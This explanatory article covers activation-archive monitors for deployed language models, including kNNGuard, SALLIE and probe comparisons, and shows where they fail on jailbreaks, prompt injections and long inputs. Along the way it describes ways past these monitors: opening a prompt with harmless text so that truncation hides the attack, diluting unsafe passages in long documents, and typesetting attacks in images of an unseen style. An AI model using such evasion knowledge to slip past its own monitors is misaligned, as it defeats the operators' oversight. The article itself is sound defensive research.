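# Monitoring deployed language models by comparing their activations with archives of known cases

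## What an activation archive is and how a comparison becomes an alarm

A large language model is a program that continues text. It turns the text into long lists of numbers and transforms them many times before it produces the next word. Researchers call the intermediate lists activations. Whoever runs the model can read them with almost no extra computation, because the model already produces them.

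Companies that deploy language models often use a monitor to catch harmful requests and answers that the model's own safety training misses. The usual monitor is a second language model that classifies the text. An activation monitor instead examines the first model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes the text. Some activation monitors keep an archive (also called a "bank" or "reference set") of activations from past cases already judged benign or harmful. When a new request arrives, the monitor compares its activations with the stored ones. It raises an alarm if they are close to those of harmful cases, or if they are not close to any in the archive.

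Operators typically use this method to detect openly harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) and prompt injections (instructions an attacker plants in material the model processes, such as a web page or an email). The method is appealing because an operator who discovers a new attack can add it to the archive the same day. It is unclear whether this approach works outside the laboratory, where real harm is rare, reviewers have limited time, traffic changes, operators replace their models, and attackers adapt. How much each of these conditions weakens the monitoring depends on how the comparison works.

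### What goes into the archive

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token gets a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, has 32 layers and 2,560 numbers per vector.

A layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. Two parts of the layer contribute: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. For one token at layer $\ell$,

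$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \Delta_{\text{attention}}^{(\ell)} + \Delta_{\text{feed-forward}}^{(\ell)}$$

The running total $h$ is the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), following Elhage and colleagues (2021), describes it as the shared channel through which all the model's components communicate. That makes it the natural place to attach a monitor.

A 1,000-token prompt produces 32,000 of these vectors in Qwen3.5-4B, or about 82 million numbers. Most archives keep only the vectors at the last token of the prompt, from one layer or several. In these models, a token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so the last position is the only one with access to the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains. The vectors there are also available before the model starts its answer.

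An alternative to using the last token's vector is to average the vectors of all tokens. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, tried both for a detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections. The last token gave better results in three of four settings, and on text, averaging caused false alarms on more than 80% of benign inputs. But the last token's single vector has to summarise the whole input. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, attributes part of the poor detection on long inputs to this, because one bad sentence in a long harmless document has little effect on that vector. A vector from the end of the prompt also cannot record what the model goes on to write or do.

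### From labelled cases to an alarm

The operator starts by collecting cases and labelling them, and every later alarm depends on the judgement of whoever wrote the labels. Archives vary greatly in size. Azov and colleagues pooled about 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious examples, while *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) uses 50 safe prompts and 50 unsafe ones.

The operator then runs each case through the model once and stores the chosen vectors with their labels. Storage is rarely a problem. At two bytes per number, a vector of 2,560 numbers takes about 5 kilobytes, so 65,000 cases at one layer fit in a third of a gigabyte. But each model needs its own archive, because vectors from different models are not comparable.

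For each live request, the monitor takes the vector at the same layer and position, compares it with the archive and produces a score. An alarm fires when the score crosses a threshold. Setting this threshold, called calibration, requires data that are in neither the archive nor the final test; otherwise the test results will make the monitor look better than it is. Azov and colleagues chose the threshold that missed the fewest attacks while flagging at most one in 1,000 benign validation inputs. They add that the error rate on new traffic may differ.

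An alarm has to lead to some action. *kNNGuard* (2026), a page from Mindgard, the security company that developed the tool with Lancaster University, says a prompt can be allowed, blocked or routed for further handling. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) mentions filtering out the flagged episode or investigating it more deeply. If people investigate, it matters what they have to review for each alarm. This alarm unit may be a request, a task, or a whole agent run, in which a model takes a long series of actions with software tools. A monitor that scores 500 steps in one run has 500 chances to raise a false alarm about that run.

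### Counting right and wrong alarms

Take an invented test in which a monitor scores 1,000 requests, 100 of them harmful.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The detection rate, or true positive rate (TPR), is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate (FPR), is the share of benign items that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Reviewers experience the monitor's precision, the share of alarms that are real, which here is 80 of 125, or 64%.

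F1 combines precision with the detection rate in one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN} = \frac{160}{160 + 45 + 20} \approx 0.71$$

where TP counts the harmful items flagged, FP the benign items flagged and FN the harmful items missed. The 855 benign requests that passed correctly do not enter into it. F1 also depends on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful. In this test it is 10%, and with rarer harm both precision and F1 would fall even if the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same.

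All of these figures describe one threshold, while AUROC averages over every possible threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC is useful for comparing methods but rather poor for planning a deployment, because many of the thresholds it includes would produce more alarms than reviewers could handle. Two monitors with the same AUROC can also differ a lot at a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000.

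### Three ways to measure closeness

The first rule, nearest-neighbour lookup (kNN), compares the new vector $q$ with every stored vector $z_i$. The usual measure is cosine distance:

$$d(q, z_i) = 1 - \frac{q \cdot z_i}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert z_i \rVert}$$

It is 0 when two vectors point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite; their lengths make no difference. The monitor finds the $k$ stored cases with the smallest distances and lets them vote. With $y_i = 1$ for a harmful case and 0 for a benign one, the score is

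$$s(q) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i \in \text{nearest } k} y_i$$

If four of the five nearest cases are harmful, the score is 0.8. Azov and colleagues use this unweighted vote, while kNNGuard gives extra weight to closer neighbours and more informative layers.

A cheaper rule keeps one average per class:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{i=1}^{N_c} h_i^{(c)}$$

where $N_c$ is the number of cases in class $c$. The monitor assigns a new vector to the class with the nearest average. This works if each class forms a single clump. If the harmful cases form several clumps, say phishing emails in one place and weapons questions in another, their average may land somewhere that resembles neither.

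Mahalanobis distance also takes account of how widely the cases spread in each direction:

$$d_M(h) = \sqrt{(h - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Suppose the trusted cases form a long, thin cloud, with a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along the other. Two new points each lie 6 units from the centre in straight-line distance, one along the long axis and the other along the short axis. The first has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.6, which is ordinary, while the second has a Mahalanobis distance of 6, which is very unusual.

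The drawback is having to estimate a covariance matrix, which has almost 17 million entries for vectors of 4,096 numbers. With fewer cases than dimensions, the plain estimate has no inverse, so practitioners have to stabilise it.

In *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) compute average activations for safe and unsafe inputs at several layers, measure a new input's Mahalanobis distance to each average, and learn how much weight to give each layer. On OLMo2-7B, the method reached an average F1 of 0.902 over eight datasets of harmful prompts, compared with 0.889 for WildGuard, the best dedicated guard model tested. It flagged roughly 1% of benign prompts. The paper reports storage of about 24 kilobytes per average on Llama 3.1 8B, which is enough for the averages but not for the covariance matrix.

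### Where the rules came from

Researchers tested all three rules mainly on image classifiers before applying them to language models. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, worked with handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs. For each new image, they found the 75 closest training images at every layer of the network and counted how many had a different label from the one proposed. They compared that count with the counts for several hundred labelled images held back for calibration. If only 15 of 750 calibration images had at least as many disagreeing neighbours, the proposed label had 2% support. On distorted images, and on images from classes outside the training data, support for the best label was below 10%, while the network's own confidence was between 20% and 50%.

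Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied Mahalanobis distance to this problem, assuming that the network's activations for each image class form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud. In one test, with the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar images, their method detected 90.9% of unfamiliar images, compared with 45.6% for the best earlier method.

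Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested such clouds statistically and found that they were not Gaussian. Their alternative, which does not assume a Gaussian shape, scores an image by its distance to the $k$-th nearest training image and needs only familiar images to set the threshold. When the threshold let 95% of familiar images pass, this method missed 29% of unfamiliar images on average, compared with 38% for Mahalanobis distance on the same network. Image papers often treat "familiar" as the positive class, so their "false positive rate" is a miss rate in monitoring terms. Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five test sets but very badly on the other two.

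### Known harm or unfamiliar input

In those image tests, flagging any unfamiliar picture counted as correct. Monitoring a language model is harder because many unfamiliar requests are harmless.

A two-sided archive, with both benign and harmful cases, tests whether a request resembles a known harm. It can miss an attack that resembles nothing in the archive. The vote still returns a score however far away the nearest neighbours are, and if they happen to be benign, the attack passes.

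A benign-only archive tests whether a request is unlike anything trusted. It needs no examples of harm and can in principle catch an attack that nobody has seen before. But distance from the archive measures novelty, which has many innocent causes, such as a new language, a new kind of customer or a much longer document. In Ronchetti's experiment, the task was to check answers against a source passage, the harmless cases were correct answers, and the archive held prompts of at most 256 tokens. On Qwen3.5-4B, the average new harmless prompt of similar length had a cosine similarity of 0.84 to the average harmless archive case. For harmless prompts of 257 to 1,000 tokens, the similarity was 0.18. Length may not be the only cause, since the short archive cases came from one of the six datasets in the benchmark. Ronchetti's archive was two-sided, but whatever the cause, a benign-only monitor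 with a threshold fitted to the short prompts would probably have flagged many of the longer ones. An operator can add a second archive for long prompts, but this remedy works only for kinds of novelty the operator has anticipated.

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) present evidence on the other side in *Trust The Typical*, arguing that safety should rest on knowing what acceptable use looks like, not on listing harms. Their detector, trained only on safe text, cut false-alarm rates by a factor of up to 40 relative to specialised safety models, and a version trained on English carried over to more than 14 languages. It compares text embeddings (vectors from a separate program that encodes meaning) rather than activations, so the result only partly applies to activation monitoring. The benign traffic in benchmarks is also fixed. Traffic in a live product changes, so a fixed model of normal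 use gradually becomes inaccurate, a problem known as concept drift.

### An archive or a probe

The main rival to an archive is a probe, a small classifier trained on the same activations. The simplest kind computes

$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $w$ is a list of learned weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. After training, the operator can throw the cases away and keep only the rule, which for Qwen3.5-4B would be 2,561 numbers.

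A probe is trained to find the directions that matter, but cosine distance doesn't use labels. If most of the variation between prompts comes from topic or length, the nearest neighbours will share a topic or length, whatever their labels. Mahalanobis distance corrects for spread by giving more weight to directions that vary little, but those directions may have nothing to do with harm. *Activation Monitoring* reports that simple probes compete with strong text classifiers and that the two kinds of monitor make uncorrelated errors. These results are a reason to run both, and to test any activation monitor, whether it uses an archive or a probe, against a text-only classifier to see whether the activations add anything.

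In return, an archive gives access to individual cases, so edits can stay local. Under a plain nearest-neighbour vote, removing one mislabelled case changes the scores only of requests that had it among their neighbours, while retraining a probe can change the score of any request. Archives are also quick to build. Abdelfattah and colleagues can build a new 100-prompt archive in under 10 seconds, whereas Mindgard reports that fine-tuning the same language model as a classifier takes nearly seven hours. Speed is a weaker argument for choosing an archive over a probe, because probes are also quick to train.

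An archive also lets a reviewer see the evidence behind an alarm. Papernot and McDaniel emphasized that the neighbours behind a decision are themselves an explanation that a person can inspect. A reviewer who opens an alarm and finds four old phishing requests can compare them with the new request, which a score of 0.8 alone would not allow. The neighbours may still be close for a bad reason, such as similar length, and the reviewer would have to notice that. To show the cases, the operator has to keep their text, which with real traffic means storing harmful and private material.

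## kNNGuard: a lookup against 100 labelled prompts

kNNGuard is about as small as a two-sided archive gets. Abdelfattah and colleagues, who released it in July 2026, store 50 prompts that a system should allow and 50 that it should reject, and score each new prompt against those 100. SALLIE, the detector of Azov and colleagues, takes a similar vote over about 65,000 cases. With only 100 prompts, one person can read the whole archive in an hour or so and rewrite it whenever the policy changes.

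kNNGuard can use the same method to reject prompts that are harmless but off-topic. For example, if a company wants its coding assistant to turn away medical questions, one side of the archive holds coding prompts and the other holds off-topic prompts.

Peter Garraghan, one of the paper's three authors, is a professor at Lancaster University and the founder and chief science officer of Mindgard, according to IT Brief UK. The results therefore come partly from a company with a commercial interest in the tool, which makes a later audit by another researcher more valuable.

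### From a prompt to a score

kNNGuard can optionally precede each prompt with an instruction telling the model to classify prompts as on-topic or off-topic for the domain. This changes what the lookup measures. At the last token the model is about to answer, so the activation vector there probably already reflects its answer, and comparing the vector with the archive partly decodes that answer. With the instruction, Abdelfattah and colleagues found that activations separated the two classes better than ordinary text embeddings did, by up to 89% on the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points lie to their own class than to the other.

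A deployed assistant processes the prompt under its own instructions rather than kNNGuard's, so the operator cannot reuse the assistant's activations. kNNGuard needs a separate model run, though the model can be small.

Ronchetti sets out the formulas for the remaining steps. kNNGuard takes the last token's vector at nine layers, spaced evenly through the model. On Qwen3.5-4B that makes nine vectors of 2,560 numbers per prompt, and the whole archive fits in under 5 megabytes. At each layer, kNNGuard standardises the vector $h$ using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each coordinate over the 100 archive prompts, and then scales it to length 1:

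$$\tilde{h} = \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \hat{h} = \frac{\tilde{h}}{\lVert \tilde{h} \rVert}$$

Without standardisation, a few coordinates with very large values could dominate every comparison. Standardisation also makes each score depend on the archive's averages, which causes problems later.

kNNGuard then finds the 13 archive prompts with the smallest cosine distance $d_i$ and lets each vote with weight $1/d_i$. With $y_i = 1$ for a rejected prompt and 0 for an allowed one, the score at layer $\ell$ is

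$$s_\ell = \frac{\sum_{i} y_i / d_i}{\sum_{i} 1 / d_i}$$

where both sums run over the 13 neighbours. To keep the arithmetic short, take three neighbours: a harmful prompt at distance 0.20 and benign prompts at 0.25 and 0.50. Their weights are 5, 4 and 2, so the score is 5/11, or about 0.45. An unweighted vote would give 0.33.

Some layers separate the two classes better than others. kNNGuard measures this with the Fisher ratio, which divides the squared distance between the two class averages by the spread within the classes:

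$$J_\ell = \frac{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0 \rVert^2}{W_\ell}, \qquad \alpha_\ell = \frac{e^{J_\ell}}{\sum_m e^{J_m}}, \qquad s_{\text{act}} = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell \, s_\ell$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average standardised vectors of the rejected and allowed prompts. $W_\ell$ is the sum, over the two classes, of the mean squared distance between a prompt and its class average. The weights $\alpha_\ell$ sum to 1. If two layers have Fisher ratios of 1.0 and 0.6, their weights are about 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose the layer with the larger weight gives the score of 0.45 above and the other gives 0.80. The total is then $0.6 \times 0.45 + 0.4 \times 0.80$, or about 0.59, which would set off an alarm at a threshold of 0.5.

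Thirteen neighbours is a lot for an archive this small. If the 50 harmful prompts are split evenly among five kinds of harm, there are ten of each, so even a textbook phishing request will have at least three neighbours that aren't phishing. Using 13 neighbours also makes the quick fix of adding a newly discovered attack to the archive less effective. Suppose a variant of the attack is at a distance of 0.35 from the stored copy, and its other 12 neighbours are benign prompts at 0.70, roughly the average neighbour distance that Ronchetti measured for short prompts in one test. The stored attack gets a weight of 2.9 and the benign prompts get a total of 17.1, so the layer's score is only 0.14 and the variant gets through. An operator would have to add several versions of each attack or use fewer neighbours.

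### Adding a text lookup

kNNGuard also runs a second lookup that uses only the words. A small separate program, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and the same weighted vote produces a text score. kNNGuard treats each score's distance from 0.5 as its confidence, $c = |s - 0.5|$. If one lookup is more confident than the other by over 0.1, its score becomes the final score. Otherwise kNNGuard blends them:

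$$s = \frac{c_{\text{act}} \, s_{\text{act}} + c_{\text{text}} \, s_{\text{text}}}{c_{\text{act}} + c_{\text{text}}}$$

The activation score of 0.59 from the example has a confidence of 0.09. If the text score is 0.35, its confidence is 0.15, which is close enough for the two scores to be blended, giving 0.44. If the text score is 0.30, the confidences differ by 0.11, and the final score is the text score alone. In both cases, the text lookup lowers the final score enough to cancel the alarm.

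This is a crude measure of confidence because it reflects only how much the neighbours agree. They can agree even when they are far from the prompt being checked, or close to it for reasons unrelated to harm. A lookup that is useless for a task can therefore override a useful one, as later happened in Ronchetti's tests.

### Topics are easy and attacks are hard

Abdelfattah and colleagues tested the combined system in six domains. Three involved filtering by topic (instructions to a coding assistant, code outputs and medical prompts), and the other three were general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injections. Across all six, F1 averaged 87.4%, and the sum of the false-alarm and miss rates averaged 26.3 percentage points.

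The average hides a very wide split:

| Domain | F1 | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Both errors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code instructions | 99.1% | at most 0.9% | at most 1.8% | at most 2.7 points |
| Code outputs | 99.3% | at most 0.9% | at most 1.4% | at most 2.3 points |
| Medical prompts | 95.3% | at most 0.9% | at most 9.0% | at most 9.9 points |
| Safety, jailbreaks and injections (mean) | about 77% | – | – | 48 to 53 points |

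The F1 scores and false-alarm rates for the topical domains are as reported, and the other figures are calculated from reported ones. An F1 score limits how high the miss rate can be. An F1 of 95.3% with no false alarms would mean missing 9% of the prompts that should be rejected, and with any false alarms the same score would mean fewer misses. The bottom row is what remains of the overall averages after removing the topical domains, assuming that all six domains have equal weight.

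A sum of 50 points could mean flagging a quarter of the harmless prompts and missing a quarter of the attacks. Random guessing gives a sum of 100. So kNNGuard is roughly halfway between guessing and perfect on the tasks that matter most for safety monitoring, and close to perfect on topics.

It isn't very surprising that the security domains are harder, and Abdelfattah and colleagues expected it. The wording of a medical question usually shows that it is about medicine, but a jailbreak can be about anything, and its writer wants it to look ordinary. They also point out that a benign programming question and a malicious request to execute code may share much of their language.

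kNNGuard's average F1 of 87.4% is higher than those of two Nvidia tools, but half of its average comes from easy topical domains. Llama Nemotron Topic Guard V1, a classifier fine-tuned for filtering topics, averaged 82.7%, with errors summing to 44.2 points. Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 averaged 79.2%, with errors summing to 35.9 points, but only on the safety domains relevant to it. In the bottom row of the table, kNNGuard has an F1 of 77% and errors of roughly 50 points, so Safety Guard looks slightly better on F1 and clearly better on errors. The sets of domains may not match exactly, and Abdelfattah and colleagues caution that the results are not fully comparable.

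kNNGuard's advantage in speed is clearer. It takes about 47 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 126 for Topic Guard and 455 for Safety Guard. Building an archive is fast too, though the fair comparison with nearly seven hours of fine-tuning uses a larger archive than the 100-prompt one. An archive of 13,854 prompts took 6.89 minutes, which is still about 60 times faster. For an operator who has to label the prompts by hand, needing only 100 of them may save more time than either figure suggests.

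### What happens to longer prompts

In November 2026, Ronchetti reran kNNGuard with its original settings on inputs of different lengths, using Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it, a small open model from Google. One test used Aegis 2.0, a collection of prompts labelled for hate speech, violence, self-harm and similar content, which kNNGuard's original evaluation also used. The other used HaluBench, where each item contains a passage, a question and an answer, and the monitor has to detect hallucinations, which are answers the passage does not support.

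Ronchetti sorted the test items into short (up to 256 tokens), medium (257 to 1,000) and long (above 1,000, with a maximum of 6,459), with about 250 to 300 items in each group. The archive contained 100 short prompts for all three groups. To keep archive cases out of the test, Ronchetti removed any Aegis item that shared its first 200 characters with an archive prompt, and any HaluBench item that shared a passage or question with one.

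These are the AUROC scores, averaged over the two models:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content, activations only | 0.742 | 0.682 | 0.554 |
| Harmful content, activations and text | 0.778 | 0.773 | 0.721 |
| Hallucination, activations only | 0.994 | 0.710 | 0.556 |

On long inputs, the activation lookup is barely better than guessing at detecting either harmful content or hallucinations. Combining it with text helps with harmful content but does not help with hallucinations, where the combined score on long inputs is 0.557.

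Even on short inputs, which suit the archive best, the activation lookup scores only 0.742 on harmful content. This is consistent with the weak security results implied by the original averages.

### Why the activation lookup fails

Ronchetti names three causes. The most important for the activation lookup is a difference in length between the archived prompts and the incoming ones. Last-token activations drift as prompts get longer, but a lookup with an archive of short prompts standardises every new prompt's activations using averages from short prompts.

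A toy example with two coordinates shows why this does so much damage. Suppose one coordinate tracks harm, the other tracks length, and both vary by about 1 around zero in the short archive. A long prompt might have a length coordinate of 20, so after standardisation a long harmful prompt is (1, 20) and a long harmless one is (−1, 20). Cosine distance depends only on direction, and these vectors point almost the same way, with a similarity of 0.995. They therefore get nearly the same neighbours and nearly the same score. In an archive of long prompts, the length coordinate would average 20, and subtracting that average would leave (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which point in opposite directions.

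On HaluBench, the average distance to the 13 nearest neighbours rose from 0.706 to 0.869 on Qwen3.5-4B as the inputs outgrew the archive, and from 0.676 to 0.842 on Gemma. At 0.869, even the nearest cases are almost perpendicular to the new prompt. kNNGuard ignores this, since its vote depends only on the relative sizes of the 13 distances. An operator could log the average distance and treat a jump as a warning that the archive no longer fits the traffic.

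Length probably doesn't explain all of the drift on HaluBench, though. On Qwen3.5-4B, the similarity between new harmless items and the harmless archive cases drops to 0.18 for medium items, then recovers slightly to 0.255 for long ones. Gemma showed the same partial recovery, from 0.063 to 0.248. If length alone caused the drift, the long items should be the least similar to the archive, so the change of source dataset may be part of the cause. The drop on Aegis is easier to attribute to length, because all of its prompts come from a single collection.

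The second cause affects the text lookup. MiniLM reads only the first 256 tokens. HaluBench items put the passage before the question and answer, so MiniLM stops before the question starts in 61 to 66% of medium items and all of the long ones. But truncation doesn't fully explain the failure, because the text lookup is close to guessing even on short items that fit completely (0.513 to 0.523). Checking whether an answer follows from a passage requires comparing details, and a general summary of meaning leaves out too many of them.

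Truncating prompts to their first 256 tokens does surprisingly little harm on Aegis. The text lookup alone scored 0.811 and 0.758 on the long prompts in the two models' tests, far above the activation lookup. Those prompts contain harmful content throughout, so the first 256 tokens are usually enough, and truncation also makes the prompts as long as those in the archive. A real attacker could exploit the truncation by opening with a page of harmless text.

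The third cause is dilution, the weakness of a single last-token vector on long documents. Aegis is a mild test of dilution because its harmful content is evenly spread. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, tested it directly on 15 guard models, which classify text without using an archive. They hid a short unsafe passage in harmless Wikipedia text and increased the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. The models' average detection rate fell from 76% to 25%. As a control, they filled the same lengths with repeated copies of the unsafe passage, so that nothing diluted it, and detection fell only from 85% to 68%. Dilution therefore reduced detection much more than length alone did.

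Chen and colleagues also measured attention in six of the guards. At the token where the guard gives its verdict, the share of attention going to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of three to five over the same range of lengths. kNNGuard also reads the last token, so it likely has the same weakness. The guards' average success rate on safe text fell by only about one point, so an operator who watched only for false alarms would have noticed very little.

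### Repairs that work on one task

Ronchetti tried several fixes that require no training. The simplest mixes short and long prompts in one archive of 100. Another keeps the archive of short prompts and adds a second archive of 50 allowed and 50 rejected prompts, each longer than 512 tokens. The monitor compares new prompts of more than 256 tokens with this second archive, which has its own averages and layer weights. Ronchetti then replaced MiniLM with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a text encoder that can process up to 32,768 tokens.

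The last repair is to score a long prompt in windows. The model already computes activations at every token, so the monitor can read them at every 256th token during the same run. It scores each position against the archive and averages the two highest scores. This worked slightly better than taking the single highest score, with an AUROC of 0.828 against 0.815 on long harmful content. The text lookup processes overlapping chunks of about 256 tokens separately, so that a sentence on a boundary stays whole in at least one chunk.

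For inputs above 1,000 tokens, the AUROC scores were as follows. The last two rows build on the separate archives.

| | Harm: activations | Harm: text | Harm: combined | Hallucination: activations | Hallucination: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short archive | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.721 | 0.556 | 0.557 |
| Mixed archive | 0.672 | 0.895 | 0.876 | 0.570 | 0.554 |
| Separate archives by length | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.886 | 0.607 | 0.515 |
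| With the longer text encoder | 0.722 | 0.847 | 0.828 | 0.607 | 0.522 |
| With windows as well | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.562 | 0.484 |

The repairs work well on harmful content. Matching the archive to the prompt length recovers most of the activation lookup's lost score, and using windows raises the score to 0.828, higher than on short prompts. A mixed archive is less attractive than separate archives. Using separate archives doesn't change scores on short prompts, whereas mixing them lowers the combined score there from 0.810 to 0.791 on Qwen3.5-4B and from 0.746 to 0.700 on Gemma.

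In every row of the table, a lookup that uses only the prompt's words scores higher than the activation lookup. With separate archives, it reaches 0.894 alone and 0.886 when combined with activations, so the activations add nothing there. The text lookup also scores higher on medium prompts with every archive. On this evidence, an operator who moderates long documents could use the text lookup alone, with an archive matched by length, without losing performance.

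Hallucinations are the opposite case. All the signal is in the activations rather than the text, because the model has compared the answer with the passage by the time it reaches the last token. On medium items, the mixed archive raises the activation lookup's score from 0.710 to 0.853, while separate archives lower it to 0.649. Ronchetti attributes this to medium items falling partly in the gap between the short archive, which stops at 256 tokens, and the long one, which starts above 512. That can't be the full reason, because separate archives did better on Aegis, which has the same gap. The mixed archive may also have benefited from more variety, since it draws on three source datasets and the long one draws on two.

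None of the repairs makes hallucination detection work well on long passages, where the best score is 0.607. Using windows lowers the score because the answer comes at the very end, and activations from the middle of the passage can't reflect whether a later answer agrees with it. Combining the two lookups also lowers the score, from 0.607 to 0.515 with separate archives, because a text lookup with no useful signal can still produce high-confidence results. Ronchetti recommends switching off the text lookup for this task.

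Ronchetti reports AUROC within each length group but does not set a threshold, which a deployment needs. A high AUROC among long prompts shows that harmful ones rank above harmless ones of similar length, but one threshold for all traffic might still flag far more long prompts than short ones. Windows add to this risk because a prompt of 6,400 tokens has 25 of them, and the highest scores among 25 will tend to exceed those among five, even if every window is harmless. An operator would probably need a separate threshold for each range of lengths, with enough benign traffic in each to set it.

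### When distance measures the wrong property

The problem with length was fairly easy to find, because anyone can count tokens. A prompt's language, formatting or source could cause the same failure and be harder to spot. kNNGuard's layer weights give little protection against this, because all 2,560 standardised coordinates within a layer count equally.

Training a probe does not remove the problem. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) found this for agents that read emails, files and other tool outputs, in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. They fitted a classifier with no access to the model, using only seven numbers that describe the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. Its AUROC was 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual evaluation, but fell to 0.65 to 0.75 against "clean twins", the same moments in the same tasks without the injected text.

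Probes trained in the usual way picked up part of the injection, but they also flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins in applications they had seen during training. Kale and Vishwanath then expanded the training data with clean twins, harmless text formatted like an attack, and attacks without that formatting. A classifier trained on the expanded data flagged 17% of the twins.

An archive's operator could use the same remedy by storing, for each harmful prompt, a harmless one with the same topic, length and format. This would take little work with 50 prompts on each side. Testing on such pairs would expose a monitor that responds to topic, length or format instead of harm. Storing them may help a lookup less than training on them helps a probe, because a new prompt on the same topic would probably be about equally far from both prompts in a pair, and their votes would cancel.

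## SALLIE: one archive for text and image attacks

SALLIE's archive is over 600 times larger than kNNGuard's. Azov and colleagues at Intuit, a financial software company, built SALLIE for models that accept images as well as text. Attackers can put written instructions in an image, where a text filter won't detect them. SALLIE uses one archive to check both text and images for jailbreaks and prompt injections.

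About two-thirds of the archive is text, with 30,000 harmless prompts and 11,700 attacks. The rest is 14,200 harmless image inputs and 8,000 image attacks. Only about 1,700 of the text attacks are jailbreaks, and the other 10,000 are prompt injections from a single collection.

### A vote at every layer

SALLIE takes an unweighted nearest-neighbour vote on the last token's vector at each layer in a chosen range, all from one run of the model, and averages the results:

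$$s = \frac{1}{|L|} \sum_{\ell \in L} \frac{m_\ell}{k}$$

Here $L$ is the set of layers and $m_\ell$ is the number of malicious cases among the $k$ neighbours at layer $\ell$. For text on Phi-3.5-vision, a small Microsoft model, SALLIE uses five neighbours at each of 16 layers, for a total of 80 votes. The threshold is 0.65, so about 52 malicious votes raise an alarm.

SALLIE gives equal votes to between 3 and 11 neighbours from an archive of about 64,000 cases, whereas Abdelfattah and colleagues weight the votes of 13 neighbours from an archive of 100 prompts. In an archive as large as SALLIE's, the nearest neighbours can all be variants of the same attack, so counting them equally does less harm. A large archive might also avoid the failure that Ronchetti found on long prompts, but only if it holds enough long prompts. Almost a third of SALLIE's cases come from Alpaca, a collection of mostly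 short instructions.

A larger archive doesn't make it easier to add a new attack. If an operator stores one copy of the attack and a variant's other neighbours are benign, the variant gets one vote in five at each layer, for a score of 0.2. Crossing the text threshold on Phi-3.5 would take four copies. For images on the same model, SALLIE uses 11 neighbours and a threshold of only 0.06, so one stored attack is enough, since one vote in 11 gives 0.09. One harmless picture mislabelled as an attack would also be enough to cause false alarms on everything close to it.

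### Which attacks it misses

Azov and colleagues tested SALLIE on 1,559 attacks and 1,060 harmless inputs. These are the results after tuning all settings separately for each model:

| Model | Input | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Text | 6.0% | 23.2% | 0.85 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Images | 0% | 29.3% | 0.83 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | Text | 0.5% | 34.3% | 0.79 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | Images | 10.7% | 0% | 0.96 |
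| SmolVLM2-2.2B | Text | 0.2% | 60.1% | 0.57 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | Images | 0% | 71.8% | 0.44 |

Phi-3.5 has the best overall F1, at 0.87, and catches all 646 image attacks. SmolVLM2 rarely raises a false alarm but misses most attacks. Detection therefore depends heavily on the model, even with the same archive.

The misses can also be concentrated in one kind of attack. On Gemma-3, 140 of the 189 missed image attacks come from a single source, Astra, whose prompts Azov and colleagues typeset as pictures in a style absent from the archive. SALLIE missed every Astra attack on Gemma-3 but caught them all on Phi-3.5. When Azov and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens instead of using only the last token's, SALLIE caught 76% of the Astra attacks on Gemma-3. The attacks therefore left a trace in Gemma-3's activations that the last-token lookup did not detect at the chosen threshold.

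Azov and colleagues also gave the same inputs to two commercial models, with written instructions to look for attacks. On text, GPT-4.1-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite reached F1 scores of 0.98 and 0.97 with almost no false alarms, far ahead of SALLIE. On images, they scored 0.85 and 0.54, compared with 0.96 for SALLIE on Phi-3.5. These results make a much stronger case for this kind of lookup on images than on text, where an operator would need another reason to prefer it, such as cost or speed.

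### A false-alarm limit that did not hold

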